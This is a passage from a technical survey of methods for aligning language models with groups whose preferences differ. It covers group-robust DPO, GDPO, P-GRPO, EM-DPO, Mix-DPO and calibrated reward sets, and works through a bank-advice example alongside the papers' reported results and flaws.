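2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(step size × loss).
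3. Divide the weights by their total so that they sum to one.
4. Train the policy on the weighted losses.

Suppose two groups with losses of 0.4 and 0.7 start with equal weights, and the step size is 1. Their weights become 0.5 × e^0.4 = 0.746 and 0.5 × e^0.7 = 1.007, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.43 and 0.57. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the weights would reach 0.05 and 0.95. Normally the extra weight reduces the worse group's loss, and the weights stop changing once the losses are equal.

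For large models, Ramesh and colleagues use a version that draws one comparison at a time and updates only that group's weight. It scales up the loss for small groups, so each loss from a group with a fifth of the data is multiplied by five. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The proof requires a convex loss, which a developer has when training only the model's final layer but not when training the whole model.

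Their simulations used two groups, 300 comparisons and 20 runs per setting. When the groups differed only in size (20 to 80), the robust method did slightly better than giving the smaller group's comparisons more weight. The advantage was larger when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. In some settings, however, the robust version of IPO overfitted. It had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but chose worse actions for the worst-off group.

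The language-model test also used IPO. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on multiple-choice survey questions from Nigeria (572 items), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). The prompt named the country, the preferred response was the letter of that country's most popular answer, and the rejected response was another option chosen at random. Over five runs, the robust method improved accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the gap in loss between the best-off and worst-off countries. The paper shows these gains in charts rather than tables, so their exact size is hard to state.

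The weight went to the second and fifth groups, which would be Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the paper's list of countries. The model was already doing badly on both groups before preference training. A correction based only on group size would have missed this problem and given Japan less weight, because Japan had the most data of the five.

The right step size depends on the scale of the loss. The simulations with DPO used 0.5, and the Gemma experiments used 0.0000005. At the β of 0.01 used for Gemma, the IPO loss starts at 2,500, so a step size of 0.5 would have given all the weight to whichever group was sampled first.

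### What robustness adds when the group is in the prompt

If a model could learn each group's preferences perfectly and independently, the robust method would add nothing. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, when the reward depends on the group, the policy given by the ordinary formula is also optimal for the worst-group objective. In this ideal case, reducing one group's loss does not raise another's, so each group can have its own best policy however the losses are weighted. Weights matter only because real groups have to share limited parameters and training time. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no significant advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

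A group can also have a high loss because its members disagree or choose carelessly. Under regime 1, where 98% of reviewers choose the same way, the DPO loss can fall to 0.10. Under regime 2, where reviewers split 80 to 20, it can't fall below 0.50, because no policy can predict which reviewer will dissent. Regime 2 still has the higher loss once the model has fitted both groups as well as it can. With equal starting weights and a step size of 1, ten more rounds would raise regime 2's weight to 98%.

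That weight achieves nothing for regime 2, whose reviewers are expressing a taste that the law permits, and it leaves regime 1 with almost no weight to protect its legal duty from interference. A noisier group would also receive that weight, even if its members had no preferences at all.

Ramesh and colleagues propose a loss that mixes the fixed-weight average with the worst case, as a partial remedy. With two groups and an equal mix, each group keeps at least a quarter of the weight. They leave the choice of mix to future work. A developer could also compare each group's loss with the lowest loss that group could reach, which is related to min-max regret.

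Later work also uses the worst-group objective. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) sets it out for answering questions about EU financial regulation, and *TPO* (2026) builds a three-level robust method on it for data unlike the training set. Neither the original test nor the objective accounts for disagreement within a group. When the preferred response is always a country's most popular answer, minority opinions within that country are still left out.

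### When members of a group disagree

*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), which aims to reproduce the spread of opinion within a group. The model first predicts a belief, meaning a degree of agreement with some position, and then writes a response that expresses it. In the bank's example, the beliefs might be "safety matters most", held by 60% of clients, and "growth matters most", held by 40%.

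The training loss is the sum of two terms. The calibration term is

KL( predicted belief distribution, group's belief distribution ) − log p(b | x).

Its KL part pulls the predicted probabilities towards 60% and 40%. Each belief b begins with a special token, so the method needs to compare the probabilities of only a few tokens. The other part trains the model to write out the belief in words. The preference term is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt:

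−log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | x, b) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, b) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x, b) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, b) ] ).

The deposit account is the preferred response when the input includes the belief in safety, and the share fund is preferred when the input includes the belief in growth. Because the inputs differ, the two comparisons no longer cancel.

Yao and colleagues tested this on synthetic dialogues based on survey questions from three countries. They measured the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of beliefs, where zero means a perfect match.

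| Method | US | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, five examples in the prompt | 0.528 | 0.552 | 0.531 |
| Pythia-2.8B, five examples in the prompt | 0.477 | 0.480 | 0.499 |
| Pythia-2.8B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| Pythia-2.8B, DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Pythia-2.8B, GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

DPO left the model further from the group's opinions than supervised fine-tuning had. During DPO training, the implied reward difference rose for comparisons that reflected majority beliefs, but for minority beliefs it was negative and kept falling. Under GDPO, it rose for both. When the team used each loss term alone, only the calibration term improved the match with the group's opinions.

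The prompted models were a weak baseline because they were given only a few randomly chosen examples. A prompt that stated the group's actual split might have done much better. GPT-4o wrote a response that matched its predicted belief 54% to 57% of the time, almost as often as Pythia after GDPO (57% to 59%). On Amazon users' reviews of 692 films, GDPO again matched the distribution better than DPO and supervised fine-tuning.

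Matching the distribution is a sensible goal for a model that simulates public opinion, but not for one that advises clients. If the bank's model drew a belief at random for each conversation, growth investors would get the share fund 40% of the time instead of 4%, but cautious investors would get the deposit account only 60% of the time instead of 96%. Overall, 52% of clients would get the answer that suits their type, down from 59%. The bank would do better to fill in the belief from each client's record, which the preference term allows. Yao and colleagues also note that the method needs a separate model for each group and that many datasets do not include people's beliefs.

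Later comparisons have been less favourable. In the tests by Wang, Ali and colleagues, GDPO had a higher win rate than DPO on both small models, but the difference on global opinion questions was at most about one percentage point (49.3% against 48.8%, and 45.3% against 44.2%). On cultural preferences, the difference was 3.2 points with GPT-2 Large and 7.0 with Pythia.

### Normalising rewards by preference cluster

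In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) tested GDPO on larger models and found it worse than reinforcement learning on most measures. On book reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GDPO scored 0.50 for word overlap with a real review, while both reinforcement learning methods scored 0.61. The comparison favours reinforcement learning because its reward was based on the same kind of overlap score. It also doesn't measure how well each method reproduces a range of beliefs, which is GDPO's purpose.

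The paper, from Apple, proposes a change to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Ramesh and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their robust method, which is unrelated. This GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, and reinforces those that score above the batch average. The "group" in its name is the batch of responses.

The personalised version, P-GRPO, compares each score with the usual score for users with similar preferences. Suppose users who want highly technical answers are hard to please and typically give a reward of 0.3, and four new responses earn 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. Ordinary GRPO discourages the first two because they fall below the batch average of 0.425. P-GRPO reinforces all four because they score above 0.3. If these users' typical reward were 0.8, it would discourage all four.

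The team clustered users of a film website by their profiles and trained Qwen3 to predict the next film each would watch.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO normalised by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Variational preference learning, which infers hidden preferences, was almost as accurate on average but left a gap twice as wide. P-GRPO's improvement over GRPO was the only statistically significant one. That improvement disappeared when the researchers assigned users to clusters at random, so the method depends on clusters that reflect real differences in preference. A film prediction from a short list is much easier to score than financial advice. P-GRPO also needs a reward for every response, whereas DPO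 does not.

### Stated weights on named objectives

Some groups agree about what makes an answer good and differ only in how much each quality matters to them. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multi-objective DPO for this case. The developer names the objectives, collects feedback on each, and chooses weights that sum to one. Training then aims to maximise the weighted sum of the rewards, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

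With two objectives, the method first trains a reward model r₂ for one of them. It then trains the policy on comparisons that people made using only the other objective, with the loss

−log σ( (1/w₁) · [ β log ratio of y⁺ − β log ratio of y⁻ − w₂ ( r₂(y⁺) − r₂(y⁻) ) ] ).

Here "log ratio" means log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], as in ordinary DPO. These terms give the policy's implied reward for both objectives together. Subtracting the second objective's share and dividing by w₁ leaves the reward for the first objective, which is what the labels measure.

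Suppose people compare the bank's two answers on expected return alone, and the share fund's reward is 2 higher than the deposit account's. A reward model for safety scores the deposit account 3 higher. A cautious client who weights return at 0.3 and safety at 0.7 has a combined difference of 0.6 − 2.1 = −1.5, which favours the deposit account. A client with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a combined difference of 1.6 − 0.6 = +1.0, which favours the share fund. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the first client's model recommends the deposit account 95% of the time and the second client's recommends the share fund 88% of the time, although both models learned from the same labels.

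Zhou and colleagues tested the method on balancing helpfulness with harmlessness and on writing long answers to questions. They report that it matched or outperformed existing methods and used a third of the computing power of the equivalent reinforcement learning. The method still needs a separate training run for each set of weights. One of their baselines avoids this by training one DPO model per objective and averaging the models' parameters. Wang, Peters and colleagues describe another alternative, Rewards-in-Context (2024), which puts the rewards in the prompt so that one model can serve different preferences.

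Weights suit investors who agree on which portfolio is safer and which will probably earn more. They are less suitable for a client with a firm limit, such as losing no more than 10% of her savings, because in a weighted sum a high enough return can make up for any loss. Weights are unsuitable for most legal duties for the same reason. With weights of 0.6 on compliance and 0.4 on helpfulness, a breach that lowers the compliance reward by 3 reduces the weighted sum by 1.8, but a gain of 5 in helpfulness raises it by 2, so the answer that breaches the duty scores higher. Once a separate rule has excluded prohibited answers, weights can describe what a regulator emphasizes among the permitted ones, such as brevity or full disclosure.

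The weights are also hard to interpret. If annotators judge safety more consistently than return, the fitted safety rewards will be larger, and nominally equal weights will favour safety. A risk questionnaire can rank clients from cautious to bold, but the bank would still have to work out what weight each score implies by checking which answers clients with that score choose.

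## Training when the groups must be inferred

A bank that has not recorded which of its clients are cautious must estimate both the clients' types and a policy for each type. Knowing the types would let it train the policies as it would for known groups, and having the policies would let it estimate a client's type by checking which policy best predicts that client's choices. The usual method, expectation–maximisation (EM), starts with a rough guess and alternates between two steps. The bank estimates the probability that each type produced each part of the data, then trains one policy per type with those probabilities as weights. It then repeats both steps with the improved policies.

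### One round of EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues combine this procedure with DPO in EM-DPO. The developer chooses the number of types and starts with a policy for each and a guess at its share of the population. Every round has three steps:

1. For each person, multiply each type's share by the probability that its policy assigns to every choice the person made. Divide by the total over all types. The result is the type's responsibility for that person, meaning the estimated probability that the person belongs to it.
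2. Set each type's share to its average responsibility across people.
3. Train each type's policy on everybody's comparisons, multiplying the DPO loss for each comparison by the type's responsibility for the person who made it.

Suppose two types of client are equally common, and a client makes a choice that has probability 0.8 under the first type's policy and 0.2 under the second's. The first type's responsibility for that client is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80. After three such choices, it is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 0.98, so the client's comparisons count almost entirely towards the first policy. If one of the three goes the other way, it cancels one of the others and the responsibility is 0.80 again.

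Suppose each of the bank's clients, 60% of whom are cautious, judges three pairs on which the types split 90 to 10. The table shows EM's progress from a wrong starting guess.

| | Share of cautious type | Cautious type picks the safer answer | Growth type picks the safer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| After one round | 58% | 89% | 14% |
| After two rounds | 59% | 91% | 11% |
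| In the long run, and in truth | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| One choice per client, after any number of rounds | 55% | 85% | 26% |

In the last row, each client has made only one choice, so the data determine only the pooled rate of 58%. EM stops after the first round because its estimates already match that rate. A different starting guess would have led to a different answer. The same problem arose earlier with anonymous choices between two responses, but it is harder to notice here because EM still returns two types, which can be mistaken for a finding.

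Two choices per client would not be enough in this example either, because the shares of clients who picked the safer answer twice, once or never give only two independent figures for three unknowns. Varying the pairs of answers that clients compare can make up for this. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can identify the types under mild structural conditions.

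The starting policies also have to differ. Identical policies would all assign the same probability to any given choice, so each type's responsibility would be the same for everyone and training would keep the policies identical. Chidambaram and colleagues start from groups found with k-means clustering, and acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point and may settle on a poor solution.

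Anyone implementing the method should check how the code calculates the probability of a choice, because the algorithm in the paper's main text leaves out β, while the derivation in the appendix includes it. At β = 0.1, the omission multiplies every implied reward difference by ten, which turns a mild preference of 62% into one of 99% and pushes the responsibilities far too close to 0 or 1.

### Four countries' opinions

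The first test of EM-DPO used 1,500 simulated people from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). Each answered 32 survey questions by drawing at random from their country's real distribution of answers. A simulated Mexican, for example, had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers. The rejected response was another option picked at random.

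Chidambaram and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on these choices with four types and no country labels. One baseline, here called simple clustering, used k-means to group people by the text they had preferred, then ran DPO on each cluster. Another baseline used the true country labels in training. The table shows the percentage of test comparisons that each method ranked correctly.

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Mean |
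|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 73.0 |
| Simple clustering | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 73.5 |
| DPO with true labels | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 74.0 |

Even training with the true labels improved on plain DPO by only one point on average, so there was little to gain from inferring them. EM-DPO gained about half that. Plain DPO did better for Indonesia and Mexico, and simple clustering was almost level with EM-DPO throughout. If each figure comes from the 256 evaluation examples listed in the paper's settings, its standard error is about 2.7 points, so these differences could easily be chance. The test questions were also rewordings of the training questions, so the test did not measure whether the policies had learned anything about a country beyond its answers to those questions.

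EM-DPO looks much better on the average reward margin, which is how far the policy's implied reward for the chosen response exceeds that for the rejected one. For Pakistan, the margin was 1.62, against 1.19 for plain DPO and 1.18 with the true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have uncovered structure within the countries. That is unlikely, because the simulation fixed each person's country and then drew each answer independently, so the data contained no such structure. Margins also grow when a policy moves further from the reference policy, even if it doesn't rank more pairs correctly.

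The scoring also slightly favours EM-DPO. For each country, the team used the evaluation data to pick the best policy in each method's set. EM-DPO had four policies to pick from, simple clustering had two and plain DPO had one.

### Two opposite personalities

For the second test, the team invented three personalities and simulated their choices among phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The first two personalities had exactly opposite tastes. Each simulated person made one choice, between two phrases or among three.

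| Method | First (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Third (40%) | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 | 58.0 |
| Simple clustering, choices between two | 54.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 56.1 |
| Simple clustering, choices among three | 56.0 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 57.3 |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 | 58.0 |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
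| DPO with true labels | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 74.4 |

Plain DPO served the third personality better than any other method except training on the true labels. The other two personalities have opposite preferences, so their choices cancel and the pooled data mostly reflects the third's taste. With choices between two phrases, EM-DPO did no better overall than plain DPO, as expected from the theory. Choices among three helped, but EM-DPO still gained only 2.4 of the 16.4 points between plain DPO and training on the true labels. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the amount of data, because the true-label models also had a lot of it.

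With one choice per person, EM-DPO could not pool several choices from the same person. The opinion test had 32 choices per person, but the countries mostly agreed. Neither test covers the case that seems to suit the method best, where people with strongly opposed preferences each make several comparisons.

### Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO

Bohne and colleagues use the same alternation in Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO, but neither method needs to know who made a comparison. Each has several policies, called experts, and combines them into one:

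π(y | x) = w₁(x) π₁(y | x) + … + w_K(x) π_K(y | x).

The weights add up to one. In Mix-DPO, they are the same for every prompt. In MoE-DPO, a gate sets them from the prompt. Each expert k has its own reward function r_k, and the chance that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is

P = Σ_k w_k(x) · σ_k, where σ_k = σ( r_k(x, y⁺) − r_k(x, y⁻) ).

This is the mixture of Bradley–Terry models from the bank example, with weights that can depend on the prompt. Bohne and colleagues found that maximising log P directly gave unstable gradients, so they maximise a lower bound instead. For any responsibilities q_k that add up to one,

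log P ≥ Σ_k q_k · log( w_k(x) σ_k / q_k ).

The bound holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The two sides are equal when q_k = w_k(x) σ_k / Σ_j w_j(x) σ_j. This value of q_k is also the responsibility EM-DPO would calculate for someone who made only this comparison.

Once the responsibilities are fixed, the bound separates into one loss for each expert and one for the gate. The loss for expert k is

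−q_k · log σ( β log ratio of y⁺ − β log ratio of y⁻ + log [ s_k(y⁺) / s_k(y⁻) ] ),

where "log ratio" compares the expert with its reference policy, as in ordinary DPO. The extra quantity s_k(y) is expert k's share of the mixture's reward, w_k(x) exp( r_k(x, y) ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all experts. The gate's loss is −Σ_k q_k log w_k(x), which trains it to predict from the prompt how responsible each expert will be. Mix-DPO has no gate and sets each weight to the expert's average responsibility.

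### A theorem whose proof gives a different formula

The s_k term comes from the paper's Theorem 4, which gives the best policy for each expert. In the theorem, this policy is the expert's reference policy multiplied by exp( r_k / β ) and divided by a constant, as in ordinary DPO. In the proof, the formula is the same except that an adjusted reward, r_k − log( s_k / w_k ), replaces r_k.

The difference matters because the adjustment makes the reward the same for every expert. Let r = log Σ_j w_j exp( r_j ) be the reward that Bohne and colleagues assign to the mixture as a whole. Then s_k = w_k exp( r_k − r ), so the adjusted reward for expert k is r_k − ( r_k − r ) = r.

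Suppose two experts have equal weights, β is 0.5, and the reference policy is even. The cautious expert gives the deposit account a reward of 2.2 and the share fund 0, and the growth expert does the reverse. Under the formula in the theorem, the cautious expert recommends the deposit account 99% of the time. Under the formula in the proof, both answers get the same mixture reward, log( ½e^2.2 + ½ ) = 1.61, so both experts recommend each answer half the time.

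The proof is correct for the paper's stated objective, which gives every expert the mixture's reward and does nothing to make the experts specialise. To serve different types, a developer needs the theorem's formula, which follows from giving each expert an objective with its own reward. The s_k term then disappears, leaving the ordinary DPO loss multiplied by q_k.

The poster by Bohne and colleagues multiplies each expert's DPO loss by w_k(x) instead of q_k. Taken literally, this would also prevent the experts from specialising on disagreements about the same prompt. Because w_k(x) does not depend on which response won, every label for that prompt would have the same weight for a given expert, so each expert would fit the pooled rate. The poster presents the result as informal, so the formula may be shorthand.

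The full paper also has a sign error in an optional refinement. Bohne and colleagues recommend spreading responsibility evenly among the experts early in training and making the assignments more confident later, but their formula for the adjusted responsibilities reverses the signs of the two effects. Increasing the setting meant to make assignments more confident would therefore make them more even.

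### Tests on film and book reviews

The Mix-DPO experiments used GPT-2 to generate reviews for 25,000 film prompts and three automatic scorers to label pairs of reviews for positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar. In the main version, the experts are three heads, or final layers, on one shared model. The evaluation used 10,000 test prompts.

| Model | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
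|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Mix-DPO | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Mix-DPO, weights fixed at one third | 0.646 | 0.318 | 0.239 |
| Head 0 alone | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.263 |
| Head 1 alone | 0.720 | 0.394 | 0.213 |
| Head 2 alone | 0.632 | 0.342 | 0.267 |

Mix-DPO did better than plain DPO on sentiment and grammar but worse on informativeness (0.326 against 0.363). Learning the weights instead of fixing them made little difference.

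The mixture was also less informative than any of its heads. If the system had picked one head at random for each review, its score would have been close to the heads' average of 0.377, so it probably averaged their predictions for each token. This can produce text that none of the heads would write. If a bank's system averaged a cautious adviser's predictions with a bold one's, for example, an answer might start with one recommendation and end with the other.

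Three separate copies of GPT-2 scored 0.664 for sentiment and 0.350 for informativeness. Their grammar score is 0.465 in the main text and 0.232 in the appendix. The appendix figure is more plausible, since the copies individually scored between 0.198 and 0.243.

Bohne and colleagues report that the heads clearly specialised, but the responsibilities hardly moved. They all started at 0.33 and ended at about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, averaged over the comparisons for the corresponding criterion. Even one comparison could have separated the heads more than that, since a head that predicted the label with certainty while the other two gave it 50% would have a responsibility of 0.5. The heads did develop different strengths, most visibly on sentiment, but each had learned from an almost equal mix of all three kinds of label.

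The MoE-DPO test added 25,000 pairs of Amazon book reviews and used two experts. The sentiment score rose from 0.603 with plain DPO to 0.639 with MoE-DPO on film prompts, and from 0.648 to 0.734 on book prompts. Freezing the gate during preference training gave almost the same result for films (0.638) and a smaller improvement for books (0.709).

These gains are real, but the method did not have to discover the two groups. Before preference training, the team used the true labels to train the gate to tell film prompts from book prompts, which it did with about 65% accuracy. The groups also did not disagree, because the same sentiment scorer judged both kinds of review. Writing about films is a different task from writing about books, so an expert for each may help even if every reader has the same preferences.

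The poster's second test is closer to the problem. GPT-4 simulated four types of user, who cared about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. The test used Llama 3.2 1B and data covering 10,000 prompts and response pairs. Bohne and colleagues report that MoE-DPO won more often than DPO when GPT-4o judged the responses, and that the experts specialised, but the poster's text gives no win rates. The four criteria often favour the same response, so the simulated users probably disagreed much less than cautious and growth investors would.

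### What a gate can learn about people

Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO estimate responsibilities separately for each comparison. In the earlier example, EM-DPO gave a client who made three consistent choices a responsibility of 0.98. Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO would give each of those choices 0.80, however many the client made, so a fifth of the client's influence would go to the wrong expert. Both methods also maximise the likelihood of anonymous comparisons, so on data like the bank's they could settle on whatever types the starting guess suggested.

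MoE-DPO can avoid this when the types ask about different things, because the gate can then send each question to the right expert. But if a cautious client and a growth investor both ask what to do with 40,000 in savings, the gate receives the same text and has to give both the same expert weights. A single policy does the most harm in these conversations, and a gate that uses only the prompt cannot improve them.

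Bohne and colleagues point out that the gate could also take facts about the user as input, without changing the experts. That would help to the extent that those facts predict the user's type. If the training data record who made each comparison, it would also help to multiply σ_k over all of a person's comparisons before computing the responsibilities, as EM-DPO does.

### Matching the disagreement without finding the types

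A developer can also train without trying to recover the real types. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning a set of reward functions whose disagreements match people's. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score the first response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 58% of clients prefer the deposit account, the functions that score it higher should have 58% of the weight. The developer then trains one policy for each function.

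This avoids the identifiability problem because any set of functions that reproduces the pooled rates is acceptable. The data don't need to identify anyone, but they need several votes on each pair, and HH-RLHF and similar datasets have only one.

The set of reward functions can be fairly small. If a developer could draw n people's reward functions at random, the sample's estimate of the share p who prefer one response in a pair would have an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 1/(4n). The typical error would be at most 10 percentage points with 25 functions and 5 with 100. Nobody can observe those functions directly, though, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for one prompt. In practice, they build the set in stages, training each new reward model on the disagreement that the existing ones don't reproduce.

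They report that the resulting sets were better calibrated than the best possible single reward function. A single function is easy to beat on this measure, because under their definition it can only predict that either everyone or no one prefers a response. The error is also hard to measure. With ten votes on a pair that splits 58 to 42, sampling noise alone adds 0.024 to the measured squared error, about ten times the 0.0025 that a typical error of 5 percentage points would produce. The noise adds the same amount for every set of functions, so a developer can still use the measure to compare them.

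Matching the vote shares can reproduce reviewers' mistakes as well as their preferences. In the earlier example where the law requires the firm to ask questions first, 2% of reviewers' labels were mistakes, so a calibrated set would give 2% of its weight to functions that prefer the prohibited answer. The method also doesn't check whether the same people hold two opinions. If 60% of clients are cautious and 60% like short answers, a set could match both figures by combining the two preferences in one function, even if most cautious clients want detail.

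Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove extreme functions without losing all of the calibration. They measure how extreme a function is by comparing how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen person to the lowest rate any function could achieve. The cutoff needs care, because a function can count as extreme just for representing a minority. Suppose 10% of people disagree with the other 90% on every pair. The majority's function disagrees with a random person 10% of the time, which is the lowest possible rate, and the minority's function does so 90% of the time. A rule that removed any function with more than five times the lowest rate would remove the minority's function.

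### Placing people on a continuous scale

Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a spectrum rather than in a few types. User embeddings allow for this by representing each person as a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. The model can then treat a client as somewhat cautious, rather than as 70% likely to be very cautious. Variational preference learning, the method that left a wide gap between clusters in the film prediction test, infers these numbers from a sample of the person's own comparisons.

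The method gets around the identifiability problem by using comparisons that it can link to one person and by assuming that people who have chosen alike so far will continue to do so. It can fail through posterior collapse, in which the reward model learns to ignore the person's numbers and goes back to fitting one reward for everybody. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports this collapse in some tests and notes that the method needs the same number of comparisons from every new user. Both findings come from researchers who were comparing the method with their own.

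Their method, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), can use comparisons with no record of who made them. It has four steps:

1. Train an encoder that turns each option into a list of numbers.
2. For every comparison, subtract the rejected option's numbers from the chosen option's.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the few directions along which these differences vary most. Keep each direction and its opposite.
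4. Ask a new user for some comparisons, and give more weight to the directions that predict them better. The weighted sum of the directions is the user's reward function.

The anonymous labels contribute very little to the third step, though it might seem to recover the crowd's disagreements from them. Reversing a label reverses the sign of a difference, but principal component analysis uses products in which the sign cancels. The labels affect the result only through the average difference, which the analysis subtracts first. If the crowd consisted of two equal and opposite types, that average would be zero and the directions would be the same as with random labels.

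The directions therefore describe how the options differ, and the method assumes that people's tastes differ in the same ways. It learns what a particular user wants from the comparisons in the fourth step, which all come from that user. This could work well for the bank if its answers differed mainly in risk. If they differed mainly in length, the leading directions would describe length, and a small set of directions might miss risk completely.

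Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated driving and robot control, where each user wanted one particular outcome. The table shows the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Task | Single reward model | User embeddings | P3L, anonymous data | P3L, identities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 70.2 | 66.7 | 78.7 | 84.9 |
| Reaching for one of four targets | 54.7 | 52.0 | 93.5 | 93.0 |
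| Moving a humanoid robot | 76.3 | 74.9 | 77.9 | 88.3 |
| Doing one of four kitchen jobs | 55.3 | 51.7 | 72.2 | 78.4 |

Predicting a user's choices did not always lead to the right behaviour. Kitchen robots trained on the inferred rewards did the job the user wanted 5% of the time with anonymous data, 10% with user embeddings and 66% with P3L given the users' identities. Knowing who made each comparison raised prediction accuracy by only six points in this task, but the robots' success rate from 5% to 66%.

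None of these tests involved language. The underlying idea comes from a 2025 method by Luo and colleagues, who applied it to reward models for text but mainly measured how well those models predicted choices. The kitchen results are a reason to test the trained policy too.

### How many types to use

To choose the number of user types for EM-DPO, Chidambaram and colleagues compared several values on a validation set with extensive preferences from a few varied users. Accuracy showed no trend, but reward margins peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that. They therefore used four in both tests, although the second population had three personalities. They had built the validation set from the true groups, which a developer who doesn't know the groups cannot do.

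If the data link comparisons to people, the developer can choose the number of types with a simpler check. The developer holds back one choice from each person, estimates the person's type from the others, and measures how well the model predicts the held-out choice. For the bank's clients, with three choices each, the average loss on the third choice is 0.68 with one type and 0.41 with two. A third type would not reduce the loss further, because the population has only two. With one choice per client, the loss would be 0.68 for any number of types, so the bank could not tell which number was right.

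The answer will rarely be this clear with real data. If preferences lie on a spectrum, each extra type may improve the predictions a little, and the developer has to decide when the improvement is too small to justify the extra memory and training time. Memory grows in proportion to the number of types, and training time grows at least as fast. In the EM-DPO tests, a DPO run took about 15 minutes on eight H100 processors. Five rounds with four policies would take about five hours if each policy needed its own run in every round.

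Small types also have little data. A type that makes up 5% of 1,500 people has 75 members. At 32 comparisons each, they supply 2,400 of the 48,000 comparisons. If most of those are on prompts where everyone agrees, few will help distinguish the type from the others.

The developer should also repeat the training from several starting guesses. If the same people end up together each time, the types probably reflect something in the data. If the groupings change from run to run while the held-out loss stays the same, the data do not determine the types, and the bank should not give them names such as "cautious" or use them to decide what a client sees.

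## Training one policy to serve every group

Developers sometimes cannot tell what type of user is asking. A visitor to the bank's website who has not logged in may be cautious or want growth, and the opening question rarely shows which. The bank then needs one policy for everybody. It may also want a single policy even when it could personalise, because, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* notes, a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety can matter more than individual tastes. For example, both types of investor should get the same answer about whether a guarantee scheme covers their deposits.

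Where the types disagree, any training loss determines how much each type's preferences count, even if nobody discussed it. This is why *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules. DPO's implicit rule is the Borda count. A developer who wants a different rule has to choose an aim and find a way to train for it.

### Four aims

Researchers have proposed four main aims for a single policy:

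- the highest average reward
- the highest reward for the worst-off type, known as max-min
- the smallest worst-case regret, known as min-max regret, where a type's regret is the reward it loses by being served this policy instead of the one best for it
- a policy that no rival would beat in a pairwise vote, which is the aim of Nash learning.

Suppose the bank can recommend a deposit account, a share fund, or half the money in each. The rewards below are invented, and each policy always recommends the same option.

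| Answer | Cautious (60%) | Growth (40%) | Average reward | Largest regret | Pairwise votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit account | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 9 | Beats the fund (57%) and the split (53%) |
| Share fund | 0 | 9 | 3.6 | 3 | Beats the split (51%) |
| Half in each | 1 | 7 | 3.4 | 2 | Loses both |

The share fund has the highest average reward because growth investors have so much at stake. The deposit account wins a vote because most clients are cautious, and splitting the money minimises the largest regret. The split is also the max-min choice, because it gives the worst-off type a reward of 1 while the other answers give 0. This last result depends on where each type's reward scale starts.

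### Why a weighted sum is special

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of anyone's reward scale, so max-min could pick any of the three options from the same data. If we add 9 to all of the growth investors' rewards, no client's choices change, but the worst-off type now gets 3 from the deposit account, 0 from the fund and 1 from the split, so max-min picks the deposit account. If we add 9 to the cautious clients' rewards instead, max-min picks the share fund.

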